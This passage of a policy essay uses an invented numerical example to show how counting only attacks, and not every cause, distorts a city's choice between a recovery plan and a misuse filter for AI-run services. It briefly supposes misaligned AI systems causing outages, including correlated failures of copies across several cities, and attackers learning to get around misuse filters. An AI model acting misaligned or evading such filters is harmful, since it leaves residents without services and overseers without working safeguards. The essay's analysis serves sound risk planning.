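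When the cause of an outage is unknown, the difficulty is paying for the response. If a recovery fund covered only attacks, a city might have to wait for the investigation before it could claim, or call the outage a suspected attack to get the money. GAO found that 30 of 36 emergency capabilities served all hazards, which suggests that such a fund would divide work that is mostly the same whatever the cause.

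### How the label changes a budget

An invented example shows how much the choice of sorting method can matter. Suppose an outage of a city's AI-run services causes a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit the city uses, and there is never more than one outage a year. Each year, there is a 2% chance that an attack causes an outage, a 1% chance that misalignment does and a 3% chance that an error does. The total chance of an outage is therefore 6% a year, and the expected yearly loss is 60.

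The city can afford only one of two measures, which cost the same. A recovery plan would cut the loss from any outage by 40%. A misuse filter would stop 80% of attacks but would not affect outages caused by misalignment or error. The table shows what each would save in an average year, first with these figures and then with a 6% chance of an attack.

| | Counting all causes | Counting only attacks |
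|---|---|---|
| **2% chance of an attack** | | |
| Expected loss | 60 | 20 |
| Saved by the recovery plan | 24 | 8 |
| Saved by the misuse filter | 16 | 16 |
| **6% chance of an attack** | | |
| Expected loss | 100 | 60 |
| Saved by the recovery plan | 40 | 24 |
| Saved by the misuse filter | 48 | 48 |

With a 2% chance of an attack, the city should buy the recovery plan. An agency responsible only for attacks would buy the filter instead, because two-thirds of the plan's benefit comes from outages, which the agency doesn't count. With a 6% chance, the filter is better whether or not outages are counted, so the agency would make the right choice.

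If *p* is the chance of an attack and *q* is the chance of an outage from any other cause, the filter saves 800*p* and the plan saves 400(*p* + *q*). The filter is therefore better only if *p* is greater than *q*, which here is 4%. The agency that counts only attacks compares 800*p* with 400*p*. It would choose the filter however rare attacks were, so better evidence about how often they happen would never change its choice.

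A better filter wouldn't justify the agency's choice either. At a 2% chance of an attack, even a perfect filter would save only 20, less than the plan's 24. At 6%, the filter would have to stop more than two-thirds of attacks to beat the plan. It might stop 80% at first, then fall below two-thirds as attackers learn to get around it.

If the city could afford both measures, they would save less than the sum of what each would save alone. At a 2% chance of an attack, the filter would reduce the expected loss from 60 to 44, and the plan would then save 40% of 44, or 17.6. Together they would save 33.6, compared with 16 for the filter alone and 24 for the plan alone. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper on defending computer systems, lists "underfunded maintenance and recovery" among problems that have lasted for decades, which suggests that real budgets tend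 to leave out recovery.

But counting every cause does not guarantee funding for preventing misalignment. Suppose the city could instead buy tests that would prevent every outage caused by misalignment. With a 1% chance of such an outage, the tests would save 10, less than the plan or the filter. An agency that counted only attacks would value the tests at zero, but even one that counted every cause would turn them down if it could afford only one measure.

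That result depends on the probability and cost of a misaligned outage, and neither is well known. There are few past cases from which to estimate the probability, and it could change with each new model. The cost could be higher than that of an ordinary error, which might black out one city, because copies of the same misaligned system could be running services in several. If they ran services in five cities and failed in all of them at once, the outage would cost 5,000. Preventing it would then save 50 a year, compared with 40 for a recovery plan covering the same losses and 16 for the filter. An agency that counted only attacks would still value the tests at zero.
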